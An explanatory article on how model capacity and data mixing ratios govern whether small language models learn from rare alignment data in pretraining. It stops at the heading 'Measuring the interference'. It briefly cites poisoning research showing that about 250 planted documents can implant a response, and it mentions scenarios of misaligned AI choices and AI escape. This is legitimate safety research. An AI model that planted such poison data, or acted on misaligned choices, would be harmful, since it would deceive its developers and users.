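# What small language models keep and drop from rare alignment data in pretraining

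## How language models are trained and what limits what they can store

A language model is a computer program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each possible continuation of a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to act as assistants. Models get most of their knowledge from very large amounts of text, mainly web pages. Those pages contain a lot about artificial intelligence, including research on how AI systems go wrong and fiction about machines that turn on people. Some researchers suspect that models learn expectations about AI behaviour from this material and later act on them. Several groups have therefore tried adding training text that shows AI systems behaving well.

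Alignment data is usually a small share of what a model trains on, often one per cent or far less. A model can store only a limited amount, and a small model can store less than a large one. Does a model with limited capacity learn from the rare examples, or does the common material use up that capacity?

### Tokens, parameters and loss

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers that turn the tokens so far into probabilities for the next one. Researchers who study rare training data have used models with 4 million to 110 billion parameters, so "small" is relative.

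Training repeats one step many times. The training program feeds the model a batch of text and checks, at each position, how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. The program then computes the gradient, which describes how the average loss on the batch changes with each parameter, and uses it to move each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each round of changes is called an update.

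Training gives every token equal weight, so a sentence about an AI that admits a mistake counts as much as a sentence of the same length from a shopping page.

### The three stages of training

Developers build a general-purpose model in stages that often overlap (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most companies publish little about these stages, but the Allen Institute for AI and several universities released the data and code for every step of building their Olmo 3 family of models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025).

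Pretraining comes first and is by far the longest stage. The Olmo 3 models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, with next-token prediction as the only objective. Midtraining keeps the same objective but switches to selected documents. For Olmo 3, the team chose 100 billion tokens to strengthen mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the models for later training. The models then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, to learn to handle long documents.

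The word "midtraining" has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes. That paper uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. Such a phase typically mixes specialized data with general text and is shorter than pretraining but longer than fine-tuning. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic, which makes Claude, call much the same procedure "synthetic document fine-tuning".

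Post-training turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with fine-tuning on example conversations, in which the model learns to predict good answers. In preference training, which comes next, the model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts and is rewarded for those that succeed, for instance when its answer to a mathematics problem is checked and found correct. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training of the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, less than one per cent of the tokens in pretraining. Post-training took a larger share of the time, about nine of the roughly 56 days needed to build the 32-billion-parameter model.

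Post-training is meant to shape behaviour, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) note in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that developers cannot demonstrate every behaviour they want in every situation a model will meet. The model therefore has to extend what it has learned to cases that post-training left out. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that in those cases a model falls back on expectations from pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call these expectations the alignment prior: the range of aligned and misaligned behaviours a model draws on, before any post-training, when a prompt casts it in a particular role. Developers add alignment data to the earlier stages to try to improve this prior.

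### Alignment data and the mixing ratio

Alignment data is training text that shows, describes or labels how an AI should or should not behave. Much of it is synthetic, meaning that another language model wrote it. Tice and colleagues had several models write news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots about AI systems in high-stakes situations. In each aligned document, the AI takes the aligned action and the text explains why it avoided the alternative.

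Refusals are another kind of alignment data. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took web pages they had scored as significantly harmful and turned them into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant politely declines and gives a reason. They also rewrote harmful text with added context and warnings, aiming to keep the information and remove the harm. For example, a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what the picture shows and why it is a painful part of the country's history. The team also wrote articles of moral education and marked potentially unsafe passages in the training text with a tag.

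Other documents explain a developer's written principles. Anthropic calls its principles a constitution. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about this constitution and on fictional stories that describe an AI character's reasons as well as its actions. Baines and colleagues wanted principles that no model could have learned in pretraining, so for their experiments they invented a charter of seven clauses for AI clerks who assign crews to trading runs.

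These datasets differ enormously in size. Maini and colleagues produced about 100 billion tokens of rewritten web text, while one of the Anthropic experiments used 14 million tokens of stories. Whether a model has room for a dataset depends on the dataset's size relative to the rest of the training data. This is usually measured by the mixing ratio, the share of all training tokens that comes from one dataset. Tice and colleagues, for example, used 5 billion tokens of alignment data and 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, a mixing ratio of 5 divided by 505, or about one per cent.

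The ratio feeds directly into the loss. If *r* stands for the mixing ratio, the average loss over the whole mixture is

(1 − *r*) × (loss on web text) + *r* × (loss on alignment data).

When alignment data makes up one per cent of the training tokens (*r* = 0.01), cutting the loss on that data by one bit per token lowers the average loss by a hundredth of a bit. Cutting the loss on the web text by about a hundredth of a bit per token has the same effect. Learning the alignment data therefore does little to reduce the average loss, and is worthwhile for that purpose only if it takes up little of the model's capacity.

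One per cent is a large share for a single source. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, note that Wikipedia supplied less than 0.1 per cent of the pretraining tokens of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Holding the share at one per cent also requires more alignment data as training grows, and for Olmo 3 it would take about 59 billion tokens. If a developer doubles the web text without adding alignment data, the number of alignment examples stays the same but the mixing ratio roughly halves. One of the main questions is whether the share or the number determines what a model learns.

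### Capacity, memorization and generalization

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) define a model's capacity as the most information it can store about any training dataset. They measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models.

A model can use its storage capacity to memorize or to generalize. Memorization means storing information about particular training examples, much as a person memorizes a friend's phone number because no rule would produce the digits. Generalization means learning a pattern that also holds for cases absent from the training data. For example, a child who has just heard the word "drone" for the first time can say "drones" without having heard the plural.

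The two can be hard to tell apart from the outside. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer. A model that later produces the digits may have stored them, or it may have worked them out. Their solution is to measure compression. They ask how many bits it takes to describe a training example with the help of a reference model that captures only the general patterns in the data, and then how many it takes when the trained model is available as well. The difference is what the trained model has memorized about that example:

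memorization = *H*(example | reference model) − *H*(example | reference model and trained model),

where *H* is the length of the shortest description in bits.

The distinction matters for alignment data because a model might store the sentence "an AI should not deceive its users" and repeat it on request, yet deceive a user in a situation unlike any in its training text. Kutasov and colleagues say a key risk of their own method is that a model may memorize the constitution without internalizing it.

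The more data a model is trained on, the smaller the share of it the model can store. Morris and colleagues cite a model with 8 billion parameters that takes up around 32 gigabytes on disk and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which they estimate at around 7 terabytes. That estimate looks low. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* assumes four bytes a token, which would bring the text to 60 terabytes. Either figure is more than 200 times the size of the model, so the model cannot keep all of the text, even though text compresses well.

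A large model can therefore run out of room too. Gu and colleagues trained most of their models at 410 million parameters or fewer, but they saw the same abrupt failure to memorize rare facts in models of 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion. How crowded a model is also depends on how much data it trains on. The 8-billion-parameter model just mentioned trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, and the smaller Olmo 3 model, with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 840. Tice and colleagues pretrained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 70 tokens per parameter, so rare documents probably faced less competition for space in those models than they would in a commercial model of the same size.

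### Four views of what happens to rare material

On one view, models don't retain material that is rarer than some threshold. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text and found that models memorized almost none of them when the mixing ratio was below a critical value, because using the models' limited capacity on other data reduced the loss more. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, support the same view with a different mechanism, which is interference. In small models, updates from common tasks undo what the model learned from one example of a rare task before the next example arrives.

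A second view is that a fixed number of examples is enough, however small their share of the training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 planted documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

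Tice and colleagues are the main source for the view that about one per cent of documents is enough to change a model's behaviour. They measured the misalignment rate, the share of test scenarios in which a model chose an action the evaluators classed as misaligned. The rate fell from 45 to 9 per cent when aligned documents made up about one per cent of the training mixture. The difference between their models shrank during post-training but did not disappear.

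Later training may also determine whether the effects of alignment data last. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) studied a model similar in size to the company's o4-mini. After reasoning training, the effect of about 340 million tokens of alignment data persisted on questions close to those documents but faded in more realistic chat and agent tests. Baines and colleagues reversed a midtrained preference by changing two per cent of the fine-tuning examples, while Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

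These researchers asked different questions. Gu and colleagues tested whether a model could complete a sentence about an invented person's birthplace or employer, and Souly and colleagues tested whether it had linked a cue to a response. Tice and colleagues looked at which of two described actions a model picks, and OpenAI looked at what a model does in lifelike tasks after much more training. Their results are compatible, since a single model could forget most of a set of rare biographies, learn a simple response from 250 documents, and answer questions about AI conduct differently after training on alignment data. Most of the capacity experiments vary the size of the model but use invented facts or artificial tasks, while most of the alignment experiments use a single model size, so applying findings from one group to the other requires inference.

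The researchers are also not divided into opposing camps. Huang and colleagues describe their explanation as complementary to others. OpenAI trained on the documents that Tice and colleagues had published and found smaller differences in the same direction on the accompanying questions. David Africa is an author of both *Alignment Pretraining* and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Tice and colleagues fixed the share of data at one per cent in their own experiment, but they list as an open question whether a fixed quantity would be enough, citing Souly and colleagues.

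## The case that small models leave no room for rare material

The capacity view rests mainly on experiments with invented facts, at first on their own and later mixed with web text. To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need to know how much information was in its training data, which is very hard to work out for ordinary text such as web pages. When they generate facts at random, they can calculate how many bits those facts contain.

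### What a model stores when it sees only facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote a program that generates imaginary people. It randomly picks each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and puts them into sentences with varied wording. A city picked from a list of 200 carries about 7.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 200, and all the attributes together carry about 47.6 bits per person. A model that has learned only the list gives the right city a probability of one in 200, so its loss on the city's name is 7.6 bits. If training brings that loss to zero, the model has stored those 7.6 bits.

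The two researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these biographies. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth and width, and none stored more than 2.3. Capacity therefore grows in proportion to size. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

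The 2-bit figure is lower than the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues measured, probably in part because the two studies measured different things. Morris and colleagues measured everything a model stores about data that has no patterns to learn, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only knowledge about people. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two results as a range of 2 to 4 bits.

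Even at the lower figure, a model with 70 million parameters could hold 140 million bits, enough to store the facts about nearly 3 million of these imaginary people. The linear law gives no reason to expect that such a model would fail to learn a dataset a tenth of that size.

Other text in the training mixture can reduce a model's capacity for useful facts. Allen-Zhu and Li ran a second experiment in which only one token in eight came from the biographies they wanted the model to learn. The rest described 100 million other people, most of whom never came up during a run. With 100 exposures per useful fact, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Longer training recovered most of the loss, and after 1,000 exposures capacity was only 1.3 times lower than after 100 exposures without the filler. Adding a special token to the start of every useful biography cut the loss at 100 exposures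 from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

### Facts mixed with web text

Gu and colleagues kept the imaginary people and replaced the filler with real web pages. Each time a biography appears in their training data, its five sentences are in a new order and have new wording, so the model can't just memorize one paragraph. They used the architecture of Pythia, an openly published family of models, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and counted only exact matches as correct. Random guessing scores 0.44 per cent.

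In one set of runs, the team held the mixing ratio fixed and varied the size of the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every model trained on 32 billion tokens, or about 100 passes over 320,000 biographies at a ratio of 0.1. Small models scored close to zero, but accuracy jumped to more than 60 per cent above a critical size, which was larger when the biographies made up less of the mixture.

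The same thing happened when the team fixed the model size and varied the ratio. The 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies, and the 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million.

| Mixing ratio | Accuracy, 70 million parameters | Accuracy, 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% | near zero |
| 0.20 | 0.4% | near zero |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | – |
| 0.30 | 7.3% | near zero |
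| 0.35 | 27.5% | – |
| 0.40 | 40.4% | about 80% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% | – |

Both models had enough capacity to store all their biographies. At 47.6 bits per person, 320,000 people come to about 15 million bits, roughly a tenth of what 70 million parameters can store at 2 bits each. The larger model's biographies would have taken up an even smaller part of its capacity. Yet at a ratio of 0.2, both models learned almost none of their biographies.

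Accuracy stayed near zero for both models when Gu and colleagues extended training at a ratio of 0.2. They tried longer runs because even a small share of a long run amounts to many exposures, and 1,000 exposures had been enough to fill a model in the experiments on facts alone. The 70-million-parameter model was trained on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. The 410-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 200 times.

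They also measured how long the smaller model takes to reach a given accuracy. At ratios above 0.4, halving the ratio about doubled the training time, as one would expect if only the number of exposures mattered. Below 0.4, training time grew much faster as the ratio fell. At a ratio of 0.25, the model took more than 2.9 times as long to get 40 per cent of the facts right as predicted by a power law fitted to ratios of 0.3 and above.

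The same transition appeared in the loss, which reflects the partial knowledge that an exact-match test misses, so the jump wasn't only a product of the scoring. The pattern also held across different batch sizes, learning rates and learning-rate schedules. A larger batch puts more biographies into each update without changing their share of the tokens. Since this made little difference, the team concluded that how efficiently a model learns the facts depends on their frequency per token.

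The evidence for thresholds in the models with 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters is weaker. The team gave them only 20,000 and 10,000 biographies respectively, so that each biography would appear often enough in a short run. Ten thousand biographies hold about half a million bits of information, while the larger model could store nearly 14 billion. It also trained on just 1 billion tokens, about one for every seven parameters. Its threshold probably has more to do with how quickly a model learns early in training than with a shortage of space.

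### A threshold for procedures as well as facts

Good behaviour requires more than memorising facts such as birthplaces, so it matters whether the threshold effect extends beyond rote learning. Gu and colleagues tested this with a simple calculation, the slope of a line through two points. They took a collection of mathematical web pages, replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples of the calculation, and mixed the collection with general web text. Accuracy again stayed low until model size or the mixing ratio passed a critical value.

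The models that succeeded had learned a method. Coordinates from 0 to 99 allow 99 million possible problems. In a typical run at a ratio of 0.4, the model was trained on fewer than 3.5 million of them but still got 60 per cent of randomly chosen problems right.

In a second task the model had to find the largest of 30 numbers. There are 10 to the power of 60 such lists, too many to memorize. The transition appeared here too, but with very little data. At a ratio of 0.5, the 70-million-parameter model reached 60 per cent accuracy after fewer than 3,500 different examples. These examples made up less than 0.02 per cent of the mathematical pages, and so less than 0.01 per cent of all the training text. The same model had failed to learn biographies that filled a fifth of its training text. A short procedure evidently has a far lower threshold than hundreds of thousands of unrelated facts, at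 least when the surrounding text is also mathematical.

### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues suggest that a model with room for the facts fails to learn them because other material is a better use of that room. They compare training to the knapsack problem, in which someone has to decide what to carry when not everything fits. If the items can be divided, the best method is to pack those with the most value per kilogram first. For a language model, an item's weight is the number of bits it takes up, and its value is how much it lowers the average loss.

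If *r* is the mixing ratio and *p* is the frequency of any one fact within the fact dataset, that fact's frequency in the whole mixture is *f* = *r* × *p*. A fact that contains 10 bits takes 10 bits of capacity to store and saves 10 bits of loss each time it appears, so each bit of capacity used on it lowers the average loss by *f*, regardless of the fact's length. This reduction per bit is the same for every fact in the dataset.

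Web text is different. It contains some patterns that help almost everywhere, such as grammar and common phrases, and a very long tail of patterns that help less and less. Studies of model size usually find that the loss on such text follows a power law, which for a model with capacity *M* is

loss on web text = *C* + *A* × *M*^(−α).

*C* is the loss that would remain however large the model was, *A* is a constant, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how quickly extra capacity helps. The value of one more bit is the slope of this curve. Weighted by the share of web text in the mixture, it comes to

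(1 − *r*) × α × *A* × *M*^(−α−1).

The return falls as the model grows, since a larger model has already stored the more useful patterns.

The best possible model of a given size uses each bit wherever the return is higher. It therefore begins to store the facts only when

*r* × *p* > (1 − *r*) × α × *A* × *M*^(−α−1).

Suppose each fact comes up once in every million tokens. Each bit of capacity used to store facts then reduces loss by a millionth of a bit per token. If using that capacity for information about web text would reduce loss by two millionths, the best model stores that instead. It stores none of the facts until the next bit of capacity would reduce loss more if used for facts than for web text, which can happen because the model is larger or the facts are more frequent.

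This explains why the change is abrupt. All the facts offer the same return, so once the return from web text falls below that level, every additional bit goes to the facts until the model has stored them all. Storing the 320,000 biographies takes about 15 million bits, which is fewer than 8 million parameters at 2 bits per parameter. This looks like a jump on a scale from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The measured rise was less abrupt when the ratio changed instead of the model size, with the smaller model's accuracy climbing steadily as the ratio went from 0.3 to 0.45. Real models are not perfect optimizers, and these had limited training time.

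The argument also explains why 3,000 exposures didn't help. Longer training shows the model each fact more times but doesn't change the fact's frequency *f*, and the ranking depends only on frequency. The argument can also account for the earlier experiment, in which longer training did help the model learn the useful facts. The filler there described people who hardly ever came up, so the model gained almost nothing by using capacity on any one of them. It gained more from the useful biographies and only needed more time to learn them. Web pages, in contrast, are full of patterns worth storing. On this reading, the effect of the other 80 or 99 per cent of the training text depends on how much a model still gains by learning more of it.

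A threshold alone does not prove that this is the mechanism. The theory describes the best model possible at a given size, not how training would produce it. Huang and colleagues attribute similar failures to common data overwriting what the model learned from rare data between exposures.

### How the threshold falls with size

When the mixing ratio is small, 1 − *r* is close to 1 and drops out. Rearranging the condition then gives the lowest frequency at which a model of capacity *M* learns an item:

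threshold frequency ∝ 1 / *M*^(α+1).

Researchers can test this prediction because they can measure α separately, from the loss of different-sized models on web text alone. Gu and colleagues found an α of about 0.283, so the exponent should be about 1.28. To measure the threshold, they divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at very different frequencies and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 0.01. For each model size, they recorded the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80 per cent. The measured exponent was 1.15, slightly lower than predicted.

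Since capacity is proportional to the number of parameters, exponents of 1.15 and 1.28 imply that a model ten times larger should learn items that are about 14 to 19 times rarer (10^1.15 ≈ 14 and 10^1.28 ≈ 19). A developer who shrinks a model tenfold would have to make an item 14 to 19 times more frequent to keep it above the threshold.

Larger models also tend to train on more text. If the text grows tenfold along with the model, an item exactly at the threshold appears about 0.5 to 0.7 times as often over the whole run as it did for the smaller model. By this arithmetic, the number of examples needed would fall somewhat with model size, though the required share of the text would fall much faster. This is fairly close to what Souly and colleagues found, that a fixed number of planted documents works across a range of model sizes, although their documents taught a single response and not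 a collection of facts.

Released models show a similar relation. Gu and colleagues asked models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families 14,000 questions, using visits to the matching Wikipedia page as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Within each family, larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular facts, and the minimum popularity required fell roughly as a power of model size. The exponent differed between families, which the team attributed to differences in design and training data.

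*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60 per cent of the variation in reference quality across 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and 74 to 94 per cent within a single model family. Quality rose along a smooth S-shaped curve, which can still fit a threshold. Every topic includes famous and obscure papers, so if each paper has its own threshold, a larger model will pass more of them and the topic's average will rise gradually. However, the study did not vary the training data, and the researchers attribute the curve to overlap between stored concepts, which is greater in smaller models, rather than to models making the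 best use of their capacity.

The case also has theoretical support. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) treats a language model as a program for compressing text and concludes that the model learns common patterns of syntax first, then pieces of knowledge from most to least frequent. If a small model runs out of capacity partway through, it never learns the rarest pieces.

### Learning more from less data

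If frequency per item determines what a model learns, a developer can help the model learn from a rare dataset by discarding part of it, without giving the dataset a larger share of the mixture. If the dataset has *S* equally common facts and a mixing ratio of *r*, each fact's frequency is proportional to *r* / *S*. Discarding half of the facts while keeping *r* fixed doubles the frequency of each remaining fact, which may raise all of them above the threshold for being learned.

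Gu and colleagues tried this on the 410-million-parameter model that had learned nothing from 1.28 million biographies at a ratio of 0.2. When they kept only a quarter of the biographies, the model recalled 23.5 per cent of the facts, close to the most it could have learned from that much data. Recall rose to 37.5 per cent when they kept half and to 39.8 per cent when they kept 56 per cent, but fell to 1.2 per cent when they kept 62.5 per cent. The extra biographies had pushed every fact back below the threshold, including those the model had learned from smaller samples.

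Raising the ratio was a poor substitute. With the full dataset at a ratio of 0.3, the model still recalled almost nothing and averaged about 2 percentage points lower on five general tests than when trained on web text alone. In the runs on half the data at a ratio of 0.2, the drop was about 1 point.

The other remedy is to restate each fact in fewer tokens, so that it appears more often within the same share of text. The team used real Wikipedia biographies of about 275,000 people, each with ten paraphrases, at a ratio of 0.1. They added short strings containing only a person's name, birth date and occupation. When these strings amounted to 10 per cent of the original dataset's tokens, each fact became about twice as frequent and the model learned 4 times as many facts. At 30 per cent, each fact was about 3 times as frequent and the model learned 20 times as many. A threshold would produce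 gains that far exceed the increase in frequency. Discarding half of the biographies, without restating any facts, also led the model to learn 4 times as many.

The twentyfold gain applies only to birth dates, though. The test covered the year and month of birth, which the short strings contain, but not careers or anything else the strings leave out.

Later work supports the case for discarding data. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026), in *Cram Less to Fit More*, found that when training data holds more facts than a model can store, the model memorizes fewer facts than it has room for, and that the shortfall is larger when some facts are much more common than others. They used the training loss to choose which data to keep, aiming for fewer facts with more even frequencies. On an annotated copy of Wikipedia, this pruning let a model with 110 million parameters memorize 1.3 times as many facts,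 matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full dataset.

None of these studies tested pruning or condensing on alignment data, so applying their results to it is an inference. The results suggest that a developer with a small model and a fixed token budget should teach fewer distinct points and repeat each one more often. Condensing is riskier, because a shortened version of a document that explains an AI's reasons might keep the rule but lose the explanation.

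### From biographies to behaviour

A one per cent share of alignment data could be enough for a small model, even though biographies had to fill about 30 per cent of the training text in these experiments before a small model learned many of them. That 30 per cent was spread over 320,000 people, so each person had only about one millionth of the text. If a developer used one per cent of the mixture to teach 100 principles, with equal space for each, every principle would get a ten-thousandth of the text, about 100 times as much as a biography at the threshold. If a principle behaves like a single fact, even the 70-million-parameter model should learn it. If a principle is a large collection of separate judgements, each with its own frequency, the comparison is much less favourable.

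Random facts are an extreme case because knowing one person's employer doesn't help a model predict anyone else's. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* that research on random facts leaves out the reusable structure of real knowledge, which lets a model infer things it never saw. They analyse a world with both rules and isolated facts and show that the two compete for the same limited capacity. Even a model that learns a rule well still has to memorize the facts the rule doesn't cover. In their experiments, more complex rules could require more capacity, and the competition was weaker in larger models. An AI developer's principles probably contain both kinds of material. "Be honest" may work like a rule, while a specific exception to it has to be stored separately.

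Gu and colleagues also assume in their theory that the two datasets share no information, and that where the same context appears in both, the same words are likely to follow. Invented biographies nearly meet these conditions. Alignment data probably violates both. It uses the same language and many of the same ideas as ordinary web text, so a model that has already learned about deception needs fewer additional bits to learn that an AI should avoid it, which would lower the threshold. But the two kinds of text can also conflict, a case the theory doesn't cover. A story about an AI with a chance to escape may continue one way on the web and another way in the alignment documents, and the model then has to store what distinguishes the two settings or average over the two continuations.

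Gu and colleagues expect transitions to be less visible in varied datasets, because each item has its own threshold and the jumps blur together. They also could not repeat most of their runs with different random seeds because of the cost of training, although three repetitions of the 70-million-parameter series gave consistent results.

Developers often test a data mixture on a small model before paying to train a large one. Where thresholds exist, a small model can show no effect from data that a larger model would learn well. A trial at 70 million parameters that finds no change in behaviour would therefore be poor evidence about a model with 7 billion, even if alignment data turns out to be easier to learn than biographies.

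## The case that common data overwrites rare lessons

A small model can fail to learn a rare task even when it has enough parameters to perform it. Huang and colleagues attribute this to common examples, which undo most of what the model learned from a rare example before the next one appears. Unlike the knapsack argument, this explanation is about the training process, and it implies that the spacing of rare examples matters as well as their number.

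### Which features a small model keeps

The researchers first worked with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It learns several tasks at once, and each task depends on its own set of patterns in the input, which the researchers call features. A feature's weight is the amount of error on the task that disappears once the model captures it. All the tasks share one layer of the model, and the width of that layer, *N*, is the number of features the model can keep. The value of keeping a feature is

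utility = frequency of the task × weight of the feature.

Huang and colleagues prove that a model reaches the lowest average loss by keeping the *N* features with the highest utility, whichever tasks they belong to.

Suppose a common task and a rare task each have features with weights of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the rare task supplies 5 per cent of the examples, its first feature has a utility of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. The common task's fourth feature has a higher utility, 0.95 × 1/16, or about 0.059.

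| Rank | Rare task at 5% of examples | Rare task at 12% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, 0.950 | Common task, 0.880 |
| 2 | Common task, 0.238 | Common task, 0.220 |
| 3 | Common task, 0.106 | Rare task, 0.120 |
| 4 | Common task, 0.059 | Common task, 0.098 |
| 5 | Rare task, 0.050 | Common task, 0.055 |

When the rare task's share is 5 per cent, a model of width 4 uses its whole width for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. At 12 per cent, the rare task's first feature ranks third, so the same model learns it instead of the common task's fourth feature. Learning that feature removes about 61 per cent of the error on the rare task. The model starts to learn it at a share of one in 17, or just under 6 per cent. A wider model has a lower threshold, and at width 10 a share of 1 per cent is enough.

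The order in which models learn features depends on more than frequency. When the researchers gave the rarer tasks more features with substantial weight, some models learned the third feature of a rare task before the later features of more common tasks, as expected from the features' utilities.

The rule held up well in simulations with 32 tasks. In the simplest version, where each task had only one feature, a model of width *N* learned almost exactly the *N* most common tasks. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help with the rest, on which the models still did about as well as always guessing the average answer.

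Huang and colleagues argue that the power law linking loss to model size supports the same conclusion for language models. Even with unlimited data, the part of the loss that depends on model size would remain. With the exponent they cite, about 0.46, that part is about a third as large in a model with ten times the parameters, so a large model with enough data can reach a loss that the small one never will. They offer this as motivation, not proof, because power laws may not hold for unlimited training.

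Up to this point the theory is close to the knapsack argument. The difference lies in the explanation of how training enforces the ranking.

### How common examples undo a rare one

The smallest case has one unit and two tasks. The unit can be pictured as an arrow that points towards the common task, towards the rare task or somewhere in between. A rare example turns the arrow slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it back. If the arrow starts close to the common task, the fraction of the turn that survives *G* common examples is about

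e^(−2η*G*),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. With a learning rate of 0.01, 50 common examples leave about 37 per cent of the turn and 200 leave less than 2 per cent. In a simulation where nine examples in ten came from the common task, a single unit ended up serving that task alone. With two units, one specialized in each task.

Larger models do better partly because common examples eventually stop producing large updates. Gradient descent changes a model in response to its errors, so a task the model performs well has little further effect on the parameters. Huang and colleagues call the error that remains on the common tasks, weighted by frequency, the residual. They prove that the combined gradient from the common tasks can be no larger than

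2 × √(largest utility among the common tasks × residual).

In the two-task example with a 5 per cent share, a model of width 4 that serves only the common task has a residual of about 0.21. At width 20 the residual is about 0.05, which lowers the limit on the gradient by slightly more than half. The wider model also has spare units, so what it learns from one rare example is more likely to survive until the next.

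A rare feature also needs enough utility to stay in the model. In the width-4 model, the rare feature's utility is 0.05, lower than the weakest common feature's 0.059. Even if a run of rare examples taught the model the rare feature, later training on common examples would return the unit to representing a common feature. The researchers call this an "update-and-forget loop".

An older name for the same idea is gradient starvation. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes rare facts as producing sparse, erratic updates, which updates from dominant data often overwrite.

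Evidence from web text fits the residual argument less well. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens without repeating any text. They measured how much better it predicted passages it had seen than new ones. The advantage peaked about 150 million tokens after the model saw a passage and mostly faded between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens. It faded at the same rate whether the model had trained on 20 billion tokens or 500 billion. If progress on common text weakens interference, the model should remember passages for longer later in training, but a model of this size may never learn common text well enough for the effect to show.

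### Rare tasks in language model pretraining

Huang and colleagues then tested the idea on language models. They trained OLMo models, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The training data contained up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, with examples of an invented task mixed in.

For each task, the team picked 100 random tokens and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model sees two of these tokens and must predict one of two label words, depending on whether the first token's number is smaller. In the modular addition task, it must predict the token whose number is the sum of the two, with 100 subtracted if the sum is 100 or more. Each task has 10,000 possible pairs. The team trained the model on half and kept the other half for testing, so a model that had only memorized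 its examples would fail the test.

Task frequencies ranged from 7.8×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻⁸, or from roughly 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. At the lowest frequency, a full run of 50,000 batches contained about 5,000 examples.

Larger models reached high accuracy on the unseen pairs at frequencies where smaller models did not. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at higher frequencies grokked, meaning they suddenly went from memorizing examples to solving new ones. The models also learned tasks in order of frequency.

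The researchers examined the models' internal activity to check that they had learned the rule. In a model that had mastered the comparison task, a single direction encoded the hidden order of the 100 tokens. When the researchers replaced one token's value along that direction with another's, the model's answer changed as the rule predicts in 96 per cent of cases. Larger models, and models that saw the task more often, developed the relevant features sooner.

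With ten to 100 comparison examples in each batch, small models learned more slowly than large ones but otherwise learned the task as well. Models of every size had about the same loss on the task once their loss on general text was the same. At one example per batch, the smaller models matched the larger ones for a while and then stopped improving, each at a different level. Larger models also did better at this frequency than smaller models that had used the same amount of computation.

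With one example per batch, the examples made up about a millionth of the text, because each took up four tokens in a batch of about 4.2 million. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, each biography had about the same share when their 70-million-parameter model began to learn, although storing a rule for comparing tokens is very different from storing a set of facts about a person.

### Measuring the interference

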